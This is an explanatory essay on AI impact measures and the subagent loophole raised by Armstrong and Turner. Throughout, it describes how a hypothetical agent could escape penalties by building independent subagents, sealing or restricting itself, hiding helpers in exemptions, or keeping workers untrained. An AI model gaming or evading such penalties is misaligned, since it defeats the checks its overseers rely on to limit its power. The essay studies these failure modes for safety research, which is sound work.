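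Designers might refuse to count a promise that no one will ever test. If their estimates ignored it, A's attainable utilities would be zero, and A would be penalized for the loss. This would stop the sealed agent from evading a penalty on losses, but it would also mean ignoring genuine commitments, such as a colleague's standing offer to help. Under a penalty on gains alone, SA needn't promise anything, because a chip that can't do anything has gained no abilities.

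### Why not count the subagent's abilities too?

The natural fix is to add SA's attainable utility to the penalty, so that A is penalized as much when an independent SA is just above the red button as when A stands there itself. Armstrong would like to do this, but the designers would first have to define what counts as a subagent and which policies it could have followed.

SA may not have a policy in any real sense. It could be a brainless machine that only goes straight ahead, and Armstrong points out that it could even be a boulder. Suppose A sends a boulder rolling down the corridor, and the blue button responds to anything that lands on it. As the boulder passes the red button, the designers would have to work out what would happen if it decided to go south. That question makes no sense, because the boulder's momentum and the laws of physics determine where it goes. But SA's program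 and the laws of physics determine where SA goes in the same way, and Armstrong asks how the two cases differ.

His companion post of 18 February 2020 is titled *Counterfactuals versus the laws of physics*. A *counterfactual* is a claim about what would have happened if something had been different, and such claims conflict with physics for A as much as for the boulder. In a deterministic world, A's program also settles everything it will do, and A is never going to pursue R. "What A could achieve" is meaningful only because the designers listed A's available actions when they set up the problem, and they made no such list for the things A might build.

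One kind of counterfactual is well defined for any object. *Why are counterfactuals elusive?* describes it as replacing one chunk of atoms with another and letting the laws of physics run on. The replacement could never happen in the real world, but the calculation still has an answer. Designers could swap the contents of A's memory for a program that pursues R. They could do the same to SA and find that it presses the red button on the next turn.

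However, the designers could also replace the whole boulder with a robot facing south, and the answer would again be 0.9. The same is true of a broom leaning against the corridor wall. If any replacement is allowed, all matter near the red button counts as power over it. If the designers allow only changes of program, they miss the boulder, and A has a reason to build clockwork devices. The method gives an exact answer once somebody has chosen the chunk of matter and its replacement, but the designers were missing a way to make that choice.

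Armstrong had already tried to define a subagent in 2015, and called the task almost impossible. He asked whether the word covers a corporation, an employee, a person the AI has seduced, or a thousand pieces of code on different computers that occasionally communicate. A pile of rocks with water running through it might be conceptual art or a slow computer. His best proposal was to look for things that react and plan. For example, if something diverts a meteor heading for Earth, so that an event that should have mattered a great deal matters little, a planning intelligence is probably at work.

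He then explained that an AI could defeat this test by programming its subagents not to react in whatever way the definition specified. The definition could also give the opposite of the right answer if, for example, an alien agent on an asteroid would take over the solar system only if it detected no subagent on Earth. The alien is far-fetched, but the objection about programming is serious, because the subagent in the corridor with the red button already does something similar when it stands idle for two turns before doing anything that would reveal it.

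A commenter on the 2015 post suggested banning only the creation of other superintelligences, which seemed easier than banning every subagent, and was asked how to do it. This narrower ban would also miss the subagents in Armstrong's grids, which need only a short program and the ability to move.

Designers could avoid the problem of definition by counting the abilities of everything that moves, but that would include people. Suppose a warehouse worker learns to drive the forklift and can now shelve the vase in one turn, where the robot needs two. If the penalty includes the worker's abilities, the value for the vase rises from 0.81 to 0.9, and the robot is penalized if it helped the worker learn. It would avoid this penalty by keeping the worker untrained. Penalizing A for SA's skills but not the worker's requires the distinction that counting everything was meant to avoid.

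### Measuring effects instead

Armstrong's boulder example suggests leaving abilities out of the penalty altogether. If a penalty depends only on the state of the world, it makes no difference whether a robot, a boulder or a bribed employee pressed the red button. In 2015 Armstrong already thought that most methods of this kind would help with subagents. These methods don't forbid an AI to create subagents, but they stop the subagents from having much influence. Trying to detect subagents is better understood as trying to detect influential decisions.

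Measuring effects also requires fewer counterfactuals. 20BQ compares the actual world with one in which the signal that switches on the AI never arrived. The designers can describe that single physical event without saying what anybody could have done. AUP requires an imagined future for each auxiliary reward, in which A drops its task and pursues that reward.

An effects measure needs some counterfactuals. *Why are counterfactuals elusive?* uses the example of a workshop that floods while someone fills a cauldron. The flood changes many things that didn't have to change for the cauldron to be full. To separate those changes from the necessary ones, we would have to average over many ways of filling a cauldron, almost none of which happen. 20BQ skips this averaging, so it penalises both the full cauldron and the flood if its list of variables covers them.

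The larger problem is that a measure of effects misses power that an agent holds and hasn't used. Suppose the vase is in a locked room, and a robot that knew the door code could shelve it in two moves. Someone leaves the code on a screen:

| Event | Change in A's attainable utility | Change in the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| A reads the code and never uses it | 0.81 | Almost none |
| An independent SA reads the code and never uses it | 0 | Almost none |
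| An independent SA moves the vase to another locked room | 0 | Large |

AUP penalises A as soon as it reads the code, while 20BQ penalises nothing until a robot opens the door. Neither measure detects an independent subagent that has the code and is waiting.

How much this matters depends on how long the penalty stays in force. While the penalty is in force, a subagent that cares about it has a reason not to use the code. But if the operators later relax the penalty, or the subagent finds something valuable that isn't on the list of variables, the subagent already has access to every room. Armstrong made a similar point in 2015, writing that it would be "less than ideal" to have subagents still hanging about if the definition of "not having much influence" turned out to have holes.

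Armstrong and Levinstein defend 20BQ by arguing that an AI can hardly gain great power without disturbing something on a long enough list. This is plausible for factories and armies, which use metal and electricity, but less so for a password, which is a few bytes in memory.

The 2015 post mentions a stricter measure of effects, which Armstrong thought was probably the most promising for subagents. It rewards the AI for making sure that no one could later detect that it had existed. A subagent waiting with a door code would be a trace, so the AI would have to remove it before the deadline. But a shelved vase would also be a trace, so the designers would have to exempt the work they wanted, and the AI could try to hide a subagent inside the exemption.

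### Who answers for what the subagent does?

One commenter on *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* had noticed that A could build a subagent slightly worse than itself at an auxiliary goal and set it loose. To this commenter, the loophole seemed to come instead from the formula not distinguishing between humans and subagents, since subtracting Q(s, ∅) removes A's penalty for what either of them does.

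The commenter first considered deleting that term, so that A would be penalised for the whole of Q(s, a) on every turn. Doing nothing would no longer bring the penalty to zero. But A would then have an incentive to stop any nearby human from becoming too good at the auxiliary goal, which the commenter thought would be bad. Turner corrected this slightly, writing that the change would stop people from actually optimising the auxiliary reward if the agent could observe the whole state of the world. If it could observe only part of the state, he thought the change seemed "a pretty decent idea", perhaps because people could then pursue the goal where the agent couldn't observe them.

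The repair looks worse in the warehouse example than either of them suggested. If a worker is about to shelve the vase on the next turn, A's penalty is 0.9. If A blocks the worker's way, the penalty falls to 0.81, since A could still shelve the vase itself in two moves. If A smashes the vase, the penalty is zero from then on. The repair also does little against an independent subagent, whose abilities aren't part of Q(s, a). It gives A a new reason to disable itself, because an agent that can't do anything has a penalty of zero.

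The commenter's broader proposal was to build in something like the rules people use to decide who is responsible when, for example, a couple's son breaks a vase. The commenter said the answer depends on many things, including the son's age.

The baselines already act as crude rules of this kind. The stepwise baseline without rollouts makes A responsible for nothing SA does after A builds it, as if Carl had been an adult from birth. The inaction baseline makes A responsible for everything that follows from its actions, including what a worker does with a box A delivered. The commenter is in effect asking for a rule between the two, which would make A responsible for what its subagent does but not for what the worker does.

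Family rules would be a poor model for deciding when A is responsible for SA. A parent usually becomes less responsible for a child as the child becomes more independent. Under a penalty on gains, A escapes by making SA independent, so a rule that excused A on those grounds would recreate the loophole. A stricter rule, under which a maker is always responsible for its machine, would prevent this. But A could still persuade an employee to build the machine, and the designers would need another rule for that. Even a complete set of rules would only determine whose effects count against A. To penalize A for what SA could do, the designers would still have to solve the problem of the boulder.

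Turner, who thought responsibility was beside the point, replied that he had written a series of posts explaining why he thinks the conceptual solution to impact measurement is quite simple. But in the experiments supporting simple measures, the agent could never build another agent, so they don't show that such a measure can distinguish a subagent from a bystander.

### Repairing the measure of power

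Turner wanted to keep measuring power and correct the formula. In the comments on *Appendix*, he wrote that designers should probably be able to define an agent's own power precisely enough for the definition to hold up in an impact measure. He compared Armstrong's problem to the easy problem of *wireheading*, in which an agent takes control of its own reward signal instead of doing what the reward was meant to encourage. A standard remedy is to have the agent judge each plan by its present goal, so that tampering with the signal usually looks worthless to it. This change doesn't require describing human values. Turner thought that the subagent problem, too, came from a bad design choice rather than from the difficulty of specifying what people want.

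The comparison suggests a fix for the corridor example. Designers could calculate the robot's attainable utility using the actions it had at the start, regardless of how it has since changed itself. The robot that disabled its steering would still count as able to turn. Above the red button, its attainable utility would be 0.9, and it would be penalized for the gain of 0.47. The timer wouldn't help it avoid the penalty either.

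This has a drawback, because some restrictions make an agent safer. If a robot welds shut the door to a dangerous room, or destroys its only copy of a password, the designers should want the penalty to fall. The physical change may be the same whether A has limited itself sincerely or only to lower its score.

The repair doesn't work for an independent subagent. Even with its original actions restored, A is still at the start, eight turns from the red button, and its value is still 0.43. Armstrong would count SA's independence as another restriction A has accepted, since A could have built a subagent that took orders. To undo that restriction, the formula would have to treat A as able to command a machine that wasn't built to obey. The designers would then have to decide what program the machine would have had instead or, for a boulder, which way A might have pushed it.

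Turner's later equations measured A's ability to earn its primary reward instead, and A got around them with a subagent that wasted one turn, again by restricting its own future. That failure doesn't rule out every formula for power. But the sealed agent suggests that the clean definition of the agent's own power that Turner hoped for would not be enough, because a formula could measure the chip's power exactly and still leave out the machine around it.
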